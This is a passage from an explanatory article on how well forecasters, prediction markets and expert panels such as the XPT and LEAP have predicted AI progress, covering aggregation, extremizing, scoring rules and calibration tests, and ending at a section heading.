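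In the project's prediction markets, people used play money to trade contracts that paid $100 if an event happened, so a price of $30 meant a 30% chance. Tetlock says in Penn Almanac's *prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets* that markets should in theory always win because they are the most efficient way to combine what people know. Traders who think a price is wrong can profit by correcting it.

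In the first large experiment, described in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls. The experiment covered 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters and adjusted the result, team polls were more accurate than the markets, especially early in long-running questions. This comparison left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

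Those markets needed a buyer and a seller for every trade. The project later tested markets in which a computer program always offers to trade, and their Brier score was 14% better than the older type's. The advantage was largest on questions with few traders. The fourth-season markets in the table were of this newer type, and their scores were not statistically significantly different from the polls'. Extremizing the superforecasters' market prices with an *a* of 1.32 would have improved their score from 0.087 to about 0.081, closing most of the gap.

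An organizer can therefore choose between polls and markets for practical reasons. Polls are better for identifying good AI forecasters, because people's ranks were more stable from one season to the next in polls (a correlation of 0.38) than in markets (0.20). It may also be worth using both, since *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was more accurate than using prices alone.

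### Extremizing forecasts about AI

Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance that AI will reach some milestone by the end of the year. Extremizing with *a* = 2 turns this into 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or about 1.2%. If AI reaches the milestone, extremizing raises the squared error from 0.81 to about 0.98. If the panel had said 70% instead, extremizing would have raised the forecast to about 84% and cut the error from 0.09 to about 0.02.

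The formula moves the panel's forecast further from 50%. This helps when people are on the right side of 50% but too cautious, and hurts when they are on the wrong side. The change reduces average squared error only if the true frequency is closer to the new forecast than to the old one. For example, changing a forecast from 10% to 1.2% helps only if such events happen less than about 5.6% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts.

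Extremizing would have worsened some forecasts of AI events that did happen. With *a* = 2, the XPT's forecasts of Olympiad gold would have fallen from 2.3% to about 0.06% for superforecasters and from 8.6% to about 0.9% for experts. The AI Digest survey's forecast that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would have fallen from 30% to about 16%. These two events are memorable surprises rather than a fair sample, and extremizing would have improved low forecasts for events that didn't happen. But each of those gains is small, because a 10% forecast for an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of only 0.01 before extremizing.

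Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that averages of numerical forecasts, such as forecasts of benchmark scores, also need extremizing. Here, extremizing moves the average away from the figure people would have expected before they had any specific evidence, rather than away from 50% as it does for probabilities.

That figure is hard to determine for a new benchmark. Hypermind's forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, when the best existing score was 6.9%. Doubling the forecast's distance from 6.9% gives 18.5%, which is closer to the actual 50.3%. But someone who had looked at the early history of other benchmarks might have started from 25%, and doubling the distance from there gives 0.4%, which is much worse than the original forecast.

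### How the crowd did in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of XPT participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the median forecast would rank above about 84% of the participants. Many of the participants' errors therefore canceled out.

Taking the median did not cancel out all of the forecasters' errors, since it still failed to beat trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that it beat predicting no change. These results cover all the resolved questions, not just those about AI. Forecasts were too low on AI and too high on carbon capture, so a simple rule such as "expect more technological progress" would not have fixed both.

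### Choosing a method when the crowd may share a bias

For a panel on AI, the median without extremizing is a sensible default. It is easy to explain, one extreme answer can't move it far, and it does not assume that people are on the right side of 50%. If important news arrives during the survey, the organizer should either ask everyone to update their forecasts or leave out those made before the news.

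Organizers should extremize AI forecasts only if doing so improves accuracy on AI questions that have already resolved. They can choose *a* using one set of questions and check it on a later set. The best value may be below 1, as Baron and colleagues found in some later research, presumably because those forecasts were already too extreme. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that *a* gives the analyst an extra number to choose. The essay instead tries a value derived from a theoretical result, and reports that it performs well on Metaculus data. That is encouraging, but extremizing to account for missing evidence still cannot correct a mistaken belief that all the forecasters share.

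If a panel keeps underestimating AI, a better correction would raise all its forecasts of progress. Baron and colleagues mention a more general formula that can both raise forecasts and extremize them. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds turns 10% into 23% and 70% into 86%. But the bias may change. A correction large enough to offset the errors on MATH and MMLU in 2022 would have worsened three of the AI Digest survey's benchmark forecasts for 2025.

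Adding a forecast with different weaknesses is safer. If the organizer averages the panel's median with a trend extrapolation, the squared error of the result is never larger than the average of their two squared errors, and the result can beat both if one is too high and the other too low. The organizer should still publish the two forecasts separately, because the gap between them shows how much the panel expects the trend to change.

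Weighting people by their accuracy on AI questions alone might help, but this is still untested. On a panel with only six AI questions, it might give the most weight to whoever was most optimistic about AI, who would look skilled as long as progress kept beating expectations. Testing the weights on a period when progress was slower than expected would help distinguish good judgment from optimism.

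Sarma and colleagues recommend supporting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would provide more of the resolved questions needed to weight forecasters by accuracy. Even good weights might improve long-range forecasts only slightly. In the XPT, short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would probably have changed the group's estimates very little.

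## Scoring the record and telling bias from bad luck

Forecasts of AI progress have been too low often enough that many people think the forecasters are biased. Bad luck could also explain the errors, since anyone who gives probabilities will sometimes be surprised, and one jump in AI capabilities may throw off forecasts on a dozen questions at once. To tell bias from bad luck, researchers need to score each forecast fairly and have some idea of how many separate surprises there have been.

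### Rewarding honest probabilities

A simple rule would award each forecast the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so that a forecast of 80% earns 0.8 points if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a forecast of whether a fair die will land on six. Someone who honestly answers 17% earns 0.72 points on average, but someone who answers 5% earns 0.80. Under this rule, forecasters would do best by calling every unlikely AI milestone impossible, and the record would no longer show what they believed.

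The Brier score doesn't have this problem, and neither does the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so it is convenient to drop the minus sign and treat the score as a penalty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected penalty is

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

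The penalty's slope is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above *p*. The penalty is therefore smallest when the forecaster reports *p*.

Some scoring rules neither punish honesty nor reward it. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of counting a forecast as wrong if it was on the wrong side of 50%. Forecasters can't expect to improve their score under this rule by misreporting what they believe, but 51% and 99% get the same score, so they have no reason to choose carefully between the two.

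Organizers can also undermine a good scoring rule by averaging scores over the wrong period. Suppose a five-year question asks whether AI will prove a certain theorem before the deadline. The answer can become yes at any time but no only at the end. Suppose also that the organizer averages scores only over the days before the answer is known. If the proof comes after a month, that first month makes up the whole average, but if no proof comes by the deadline, it makes up less than 2%. Forecasters would therefore gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the full planned period and counting the days after an early answer as zero.

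### Brier and log scores for Olympiad gold

The XPT's forecasts of Olympiad gold, 2.3% from superforecasters and 8.6% from domain experts, show how the two rules differ. The table shows the penalty under each rule when each group's average is scored as a single forecast, and the penalty if AI had not won gold.

| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, AI succeeds | 0.95 | 0.84 |
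| Log score, AI succeeds | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Brier score, AI fails | 0.0005 | 0.0074 |
| Log score, AI fails | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The Brier scores make both forecasts look almost equally bad. The log scores are further apart because the difference between them depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

Over a long series of similar questions, though, the two rules would give nearly the same result for these forecasts. Each time AI fails, the superforecasters' lower forecast scores slightly better than the experts'. It takes about 17 failures under the Brier score, and about 20 under the log score, to make up for what the superforecasters lost to the experts on one success. The choice of rule matters more for forecasts close to zero. A forecaster who said 0.1% would need 22 failures to catch up with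 the experts under the Brier score, but 50 under the log score.

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event that happens 10% of the time. A forecaster who always says 0% gets an average Brier score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for someone who always says 25%. Jewson thinks this ranking is clearly wrong, because the first forecaster says a one-in-ten event is impossible. The log score gives that forecaster an infinite penalty once the event happens. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that if the true chance is 10%, forecasts of 5% and 15% have the same expected Brier score, but 15% has the better expected log score because it is closer to 50%.

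The log score is therefore better suited to questions about unlikely breakthroughs, where it matters whether someone said 1% or 10%. But one very confident mistake can outweigh dozens of good forecasts, which is a serious problem when a record contains only a few AI questions. Metaculus limits the damage by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. An organizer with a short record should probably publish both scores.

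The log score judges a benchmark forecast only by the probability density it put on the exact result. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) compares this score with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which takes the whole forecast into account. The CRPS is equivalent to asking, for each possible value, whether the result will be below it, and averaging the Brier scores of the answers. A forecaster who expected 60% therefore gets some credit if the result is 62%.

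In 2023, Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred of Metaculus used these scores to compare two ways of combining forecasts on its 152 resolved questions about AI. One was a median that gave more weight to recent predictions. The other also gave more weight to people with good records, and then extremized the result. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the extremized forecast did better, with a Brier score of 0.182 against 0.207. On the 88 numerical questions, it did slightly worse, with a CRPS of 0.103 against 0.096 and a worse log score. Mühlbacher explained that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions and that extremizing had made this worse. Extremizing may therefore suit yes-or-no questions about AI better than forecasts of benchmark scores, although the study didn't separate its effect from that of the weights.

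### Testing for errors in one direction

An average score shows how large the errors were, but not which way they went. To find their direction, a researcher can look up where each result fell in its forecast. A result at the forecaster's 70th percentile has a position of 0.7. If the forecasts are sound, the positions should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1.

When results fall unevenly within the forecast ranges, the pattern shows what went wrong. If forecasters consistently forecast too low, most results fall near the top of their ranges. If their ranges are too narrow, results pile up at both ends, and if the ranges are too wide, results gather in the middle. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) notes that a bar chart of where results fall in the ranges makes these faults easy to see.

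Researchers often add a formal test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of results that fell below a given percentile of the forecasts and the share that should have. With 69 independent questions, the test rejects an even spread at the usual 5% level only if that gap reaches about 16 percentage points. Forecasters whose medians were too low 60% of the time, rather than 50%, would usually pass.

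Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests in most practical settings, because forecasts are often correlated and the tests assume that they aren't. They also warn that evenly spread positions don't guarantee good forecasts, since someone who is always too low on one subject and too high on another may still produce an even spread overall.

For yes-or-no questions, a researcher can add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that happened. Luck has a large effect on scores for these questions. When Mühlbacher and colleagues simulated outcomes for their 64 yes-or-no questions, assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the Brier score was worse than the actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation treated the questions as independent, so luck could move the score even further if AI questions tend to go the same way.

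### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) applied the test of positions to AI forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned the tournament in 2019 and offered prize money. The questions had time horizons ranging from six months to more than six years, and 69 of the 111 had resolved by June 2023. Prieto used the Metaculus forecast at the time each question closed and reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

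Taken together, the positions were consistent with an even spread and showed no sign of a lean in either direction, but this was because errors on different types of question had canceled out. When Prieto separated the four types, the results showed that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though by no more than chance could explain.

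This may mean that AI kept improving on tests while its wider effects lagged behind. But Prieto doubts that the other questions are very informative about AI progress. Some of the questions on computing power were about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Forecasters can also predict paper counts very well. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) records a crowd forecast of 10,793 AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between July and September 2020; the actual number was 10,808.

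The tournament's accuracy was poor. Higher log scores are better on Metaculus, and on numerical questions a score of zero matches a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range. The tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. If these are natural logarithms, as in Metaculus's current scoring, the tournament's forecasts typically gave the result about twice the density of an even spread, while forecasts across the site gave it almost nine times. About 30% of the tournament's forecasts did worse than an even spread.

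The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. But Prieto found no relationship between the length of that gap and the score. A smaller Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, whose participants included top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions about AI, so the subject alone doesn't explain the tournament's low score. The later questions may have been harder or attracted less effort.

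Larger crowds did no better than smaller ones, because each question already had between 25 and 100 forecasters and averaging in more added little. More forecasters would not have helped with the worst errors either. When forecasts were too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. The forecasters were far too confident, which is a separate fault from being biased in one direction.

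Prieto also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak signs of the opposite bias, toward expecting too much progress. Forty-one of the questions asked whether a development would happen by a given date. The forecast probabilities added up to about 17 developments, but only 11 happened. If the questions were independent, the chance of a total that low would have been about 2.5%. The 16 numerical questions with a clear direction split evenly between faster and slower progress than expected, but only two results fell within the middle half of the forecast range. In 2021, there was no good reason to think that forecasters systematically underestimated AI progress.

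### Is a run of misses really one miss?

In November 2026, after talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), Astral Codex Ten described two views of why forecasters keep underestimating AI. Some experts don't think there is a problem. A good forecaster's 95% predictions should fail 5% of the time, and because AI abilities rise together, the misses between 2022 and 2026 may count as one large miss rather than many separate ones. If so, future forecasts should again be sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

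A short formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*. Their average is then as uncertain as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. Four questions with a correlation of 0.7 count as 4/3.1, or about 1.3. Adding questions hardly helps, since a hundred of them would count as 1.4. A researcher who finds that AI beat the forecast on four benchmarks in the same year has learned little more than one benchmark would have shown.

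The figure of 0.7 is only an illustration. The formula uses the correlation between forecasting errors, which can be much lower than the correlation between benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that scores on different benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because one underlying ability drives them all, but forecasters may expect that shared improvement and still misjudge individual tests. In the AI Digest survey, the median was 20 points too low on one benchmark, 7 points too high on another and almost exactly right on two more, so one shared surprise can't explain all the errors. With a correlation of 0.2, four questions would count as 2.5 independent ones.

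Counting several misses as one also doesn't make the miss any more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that XPT participants assigned to four AI outcomes, of which Olympiad gold was the least likely. The chance of all four happening can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so however strongly the outcomes are correlated, the superforecasters' average forecasts allowed at most a 2.3% chance of all four, and the experts' at most 8.6%. If the outcomes were independent, the chances would be about 0.003% and 0.2%. Bad luck is therefore a far better explanation if the outcomes are correlated, but for the superforecasters it still requires an event with odds of more than 40 to 1 against. Those odds somewhat overstate the case against bad luck, since people took an interest in these four outcomes partly because they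 were surprising.

The argument is even weaker when the misses come from different years. Forecasters who have seen last year's results can correct for them, so this year's errors should not tend in the same direction. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) states formally that when forecasts of the next result use all the available information, the positions of the results within the forecast distributions are independent. One jump in AI ability can therefore explain the misses in every forecast made before it, but not a similar miss by forecasters who already knew about it.

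### Is AI a field where base rates lose?

The other view in Astral Codex Ten's account is that AI is an exception to the usual advice to start from a base rate, and that reasoning from one big idea may work better. That idea is "scaling laws", the regularities in how AI models improve as developers use more computing power and training data. If developers keep adding both, the frequency of past successes soon becomes a poor guide.

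In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Only one had been solved since the list appeared in 2000, a rate of about 4% a year. The forecast was close to this base rate, though the forecasters may not have reasoned from it. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September, although formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for a result of this kind was about 2054.

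People who followed the trends didn't necessarily do better on this question. Todd expected rapid progress, but he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Forecasters can use a scaling trend to predict a benchmark score, but they still have to judge what an AI with that score will be able to do.

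The table sets out the main results in order.

| Forecasts | Results due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament | By June 2023 | Too low on benchmarks, too high on computing power and papers |
| Hypermind, 2021 | June 2022 | Far too low on two language benchmarks, smaller errors both ways on vision |
| XPT, 2022 | 2024 and 2025 | Too low on AI, too high on climate technology |
| Steinhardt and Metaculus, 2022 | June 2023 | About right |
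| AI Digest, winter of 2024–25 | End of 2025 | Mixed on benchmarks, far too low on revenue |
| LEAP, 2025 and 2026 | End of 2026 | Already too low on several questions |
| Millennium problem, summer of 2026 | End of 2026 | 5% forecast, and AI seems to have solved one (not yet formally validated) |

The seven tests are not independent, so it is more reasonable to count three periods, with large upward surprises in the first and third and a mixed result in the second. Most of the forecasts in the first three rows date from before GPT-4, and many of them failed to anticipate the same improvement in language models. The last two rows also overlap. If forecasts were unbiased, at least two of three periods would bring upward surprises half the time, so the direction of the misses alone is unremarkable. The case for bias depends on how large the misses were, and on the 2026 forecasters having had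 several years of earlier misses to learn from.

Steinhardt's second round fits both accounts. He and the Metaculus crowd forecast after seeing the jump on MATH, and their results in 2023 were good, as we would expect if the first miss was a one-time surprise that people could learn from. But Steinhardt had also reasoned from trends and likely improvements to the models, as proponents of the second account recommend. Sarma and colleagues add that superforecasters kept underestimating benchmark progress in the second year, while machine learning researchers had become better calibrated. That is some evidence for the second account, although many of the superforecasters had submitted their first forecasts before they knew about the jump.

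Other forecasts were right or too fast. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. He finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for the next six months generally took six to 18 months. Actual progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. But the scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's annual rate at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

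Expecting everything about AI to go faster would therefore have made some forecasts worse, including those on computing power and research papers. The misses are concentrated in benchmarks, revenue and mathematics. On those subjects, forecasters' overreliance on the past explains the record better than bad luck does, mainly because the misses returned after people had time to adjust. But two bad periods are not enough to show that this bias will last, and weak signs of the opposite bias in 2021 suggest that it can change.

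The record for 2026 also looks more one-sided than it may turn out to be. If AI passes a December forecast in July, the forecast is already known to be too low, but one that is too high usually can't be shown to be wrong until the year is over. Todd, for example, thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' combined revenue may prove too high. Researchers should choose the questions in advance and wait for every deadline before counting the misses.

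### A record that could settle the dispute

Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. To separate bias from luck, the organizer should open each round only after the previous round's answers are known, so that forecasters can correct themselves. The same people should take part throughout and give full ranges rather than single numbers. The organizer should also enter two forecasts made by fixed rules, one based on how often similar things happened in the past and one that continues the recent trend.

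Because questions in the same round tend to go the same way, the organizer should count rounds rather than questions. Suppose the typical result would beat the panel's median in half of all rounds if the panel is unbiased, and in 80% if it is biased. Each round above the median then favors bias by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 to 1, and each round below it favors no bias by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 to 1. Five rounds in a row above the median would favor bias by about 10 to 1, but if questions take six months to resolve, those rounds would take two and a half years. A single round below the median would offset almost all the evidence from two rounds above it.

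Comparing the panel with the two fixed rules would show whether it relies too much on base rates. If the panel and the base-rate forecast are repeatedly too low while the trend forecast is not, the panel is probably relying too much on the past. If the trend forecast is also too low, progress is speeding up, and following the trend would not have been enough to correct the error. The test should also include at least one period of slower progress, to distinguish good judgment from optimism.

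## Repeating the forecasts on one panel, 2025 to 2026

Researchers have to survey the same people repeatedly to learn whose forecasts are accurate and whether people correct their mistakes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started in June 2025, does this for AI. FRI plans to run roughly monthly surveys, which it calls waves, for at least three years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth wave, which closed on June 10, 2026, so the waves have been closer to six weeks apart.

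### How LEAP works

Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three waves. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

FRI looked for experts whom policymakers might consult, such as highly cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models and staff of prominent think tanks. Of the roughly 4,000 people on its main lists, about 280 completed a survey. FRI found other experts through colleagues' recommendations and *TIME* magazine's list of the most influential people in AI. It also invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 took part.

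Because so few experts accepted, those who did may be unrepresentative. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people FRI first set out to recruit, and only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. FRI corrects for this with a standard polling method called raking, which gives some people's answers more weight than others. For example, if answers from people with ties to effective altruism count as 0.5 each and all other answers count as about 1.2, the first group makes up 14% of the weighted total. FRI does the same for age, education, employer and several other traits, then repeats the cycle because correcting one trait can throw off the others.

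The weights made little difference. In all three waves they left the typical expert forecast unchanged, and the largest shift was 0.38 standard deviations. But weights can correct only for traits that FRI recorded. If experts who think AI is overrated are also less willing to answer surveys about it, whatever their age or employer, the panel will still expect more progress than experts as a whole do.

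Most people in the public sample had already worked hard on earlier FRI studies, so they are more practiced than typical poll respondents. FRI weights the sample's answers to match the US population.

Each wave has five or six questions, with background information and past figures. Panelists answer alone. For most quantities they give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and they explain their reasoning in writing. FRI pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, and adds prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the median expert.

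LEAP leaves out teamwork and frequent updating, which were both associated with accuracy in the IARPA tournament. FRI dropped group discussion because debate in the XPT had seldom settled disagreements, but LEAP's panelists could probably forecast better in teams than they do alone. They also can't revise an answer until FRI asks the question again, so a forecast scored in late 2026 may reflect what a panelist thought in the summer of 2025.

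### What FRI can learn by going back

FRI can score the early questions while the later ones are still open, and it plans to show panelists how accurate they have been. It can also look at what the most accurate panelists believe about the long run.

In a first attempt, FRI matched 832 members of the public with their scores on 24 earlier questions, such as Meta's stock price on a given day. It then compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% of the forecasts and more on 22%, with no clear difference on the rest. Skill at predicting stock prices may have little to do with skill at predicting AI progress, so scores on LEAP's own questions should be a better guide.

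Even a good record of forecasting AI benchmark scores may not show who is right about the long run, because, as Epoch AI points out, two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI sees this disagreement as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who judged the AI Digest survey, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

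Repeating questions can also show how disagreement changes. Murphy and colleagues split the variation in a set of forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance between people's mean forecasts

The first part is large when individual panelists are unsure, and the second is large when they disagree with one another. Across the first three waves, the two were almost equal, at 49% and 51%. As results come in, FRI will be able to see whether panelists become surer, move closer together or do neither.

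### Forecasts and results so far

Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but AI has already exceeded some forecasts for later dates. The table compares the panel's median forecasts with the results. The revenue forecast and most of the results come from Todd, who is a panelist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the figures for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems.

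| Question | Median forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, superforecasters similar, public 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Experts 55%, superforecasters similar, public 38% | 94% by September 2026, on corrected problems |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
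| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | Experts 4%, superforecasters similar | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The 2025 FrontierMath score was above the experts' median but just inside their typical range of 23% (25th percentile) to 41% (75th percentile). The September 2026 score was higher than the 75th percentile of the typical expert's forecast for 2030.

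LEAP's official record may not show such a large miss, because FRI's rules require testing AI on the April 2025 problems, many of which were faulty. GPT-5.2 scored about 1.65 times as high on the corrected problems as the best AI had on the old ones. At that ratio, a score of 94% on the corrected problems would correspond to about 57% on the old ones. If FRI follows its rules literally, the experts' forecast of 55% for 2027 could look excellent and their forecast of 75% for 2030 too high, even though AI can already solve nearly all the corrected problems.

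On LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025. The test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. A reader of FRI's post noted that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than those models combined. Todd gives a score of 53%, which would be eight problems, by the end of 2025.

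METR's May result exceeded the public's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026. It was 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters', with more than seven months left. Todd had predicted six hours, and wrote in October that this seemed on track.

The forecast of AI-assisted work was too low for a different reason. Panelists had started from the outdated figure of 2%, so their forecast of 4% meant that the share would double. If the 5.7% comes from a survey comparable to the one behind the revised starting figure of 4.1%, the share grew by only about 40%, and the panel overestimated the rate of growth.

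Slower-moving questions will test whether experts are too optimistic about other things. The median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median superforecaster expected 2%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, reached a similar figure to the superforecasters by starting from FRI's estimate of 0.27% in late 2024 and assuming that the share would double every year. Three doublings give 2.2% for 2027, and three more give 17.3% for 2030.

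Mayland then did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. The forecast could be too low if Tesla turned many of its existing cars into driverless taxis, and too high if an accident led to a regulatory backlash. He thought the experts had paid too little attention to the work of expanding city by city under different rules. If the share in 2027 is close to 2%, the experts will have made the same mistake that the XPT experts made about climate technology.

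### The Millennium Prize question

Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. According to FRI's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely among themselves. For 2030, a quarter of them gave 10% or less and another quarter gave at least 50%.

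These forecasts implied earlier dates than those of AI researchers in general, whose median date in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. The LEAP expert's probability passes 50% in about 2038 if it rises evenly between 2030 and 2040. Part of the difference comes from LEAP's wording, which also counts substantial help from AI.

Forecasters on Metaculus were also fairly cautious. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI to solve one independently and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI* (2020), a larger crowd's forecast as of November 2025 was a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one.

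LEAP panelists with low forecasts argued that gifted students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can occupy a mathematician's whole career. Some thought that language models could only recombine patterns they had learned. Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems. They also pointed out that computers can check mathematical proofs, which makes it easier to train AI to produce them.

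The base rate was little help because it depends on when the count starts. Counting from when the list appeared gives a rate of about 4% a year, or roughly 20% by the end of 2030, which matches the panel's median. But Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that the problems were about a century old on average. Counting from then, seven problems open for 100 years each have produced one solution in 700 problem-years. With six problems left, the chance of another solution is less than 1% a year, or between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030. Neither figure accounts for better AI. Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, mainly because of Hassabis's statement.

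Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had heard a rumor on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI then ran about 10,000 AI agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of $6 million to $10 million. The proof is 166 pages long, and a version in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, passed. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics.

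Specialists had better evidence than a base rate. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone in the field expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already close to a solution, using AI tools. A forecaster who had talked to people working on the equations that summer might reasonably have given a probability well above 5%.

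LEAP's forecasts for 2027 may still score well because of the prize's rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes a solution only after it has been published for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it, so the earliest date for Navier–Stokes is September 2028. Mayland had found this rule and gave 2% for 2027. If FRI waits for the institute's formal recognition and resolves the question as "no", Mayland's Brier score will be 0.0004 and the median expert's will be 0.01, even though AI solved a problem more than a year before the deadline.

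The answer for 2030 is less certain. The institute took more than seven years after publication to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and an equally long wait would last until 2033. But FRI's criteria mention only credible reports by the institute that someone has found a solution, so an early statement might be enough for a "yes". If the answer is "yes", the median expert's 20% will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. If it is "no", the median expert will do better, with 0.04 to Mayland's 0.16.

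Some panelists gave low forecasts for 2027 for the sound reason that they had read the prize rules, while others wrongly thought AI could not do the mathematics. The two groups may get the same score, but FRI can tell them apart by reading their written explanations. Todd's 7% for 2027 belongs with the second group, since he had doubted that AI could have new ideas. He calls the forecast "woefully off", though it too may score well.

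The argument about creativity continues despite the proof. Several mathematicians told NPR that the proof was almost unreadable and that they had learned little from it so far. A panelist who thought a solution would require deep new concepts could accept the proof as correct and still doubt that AI can produce such concepts.

### What changed between the first and eighth waves

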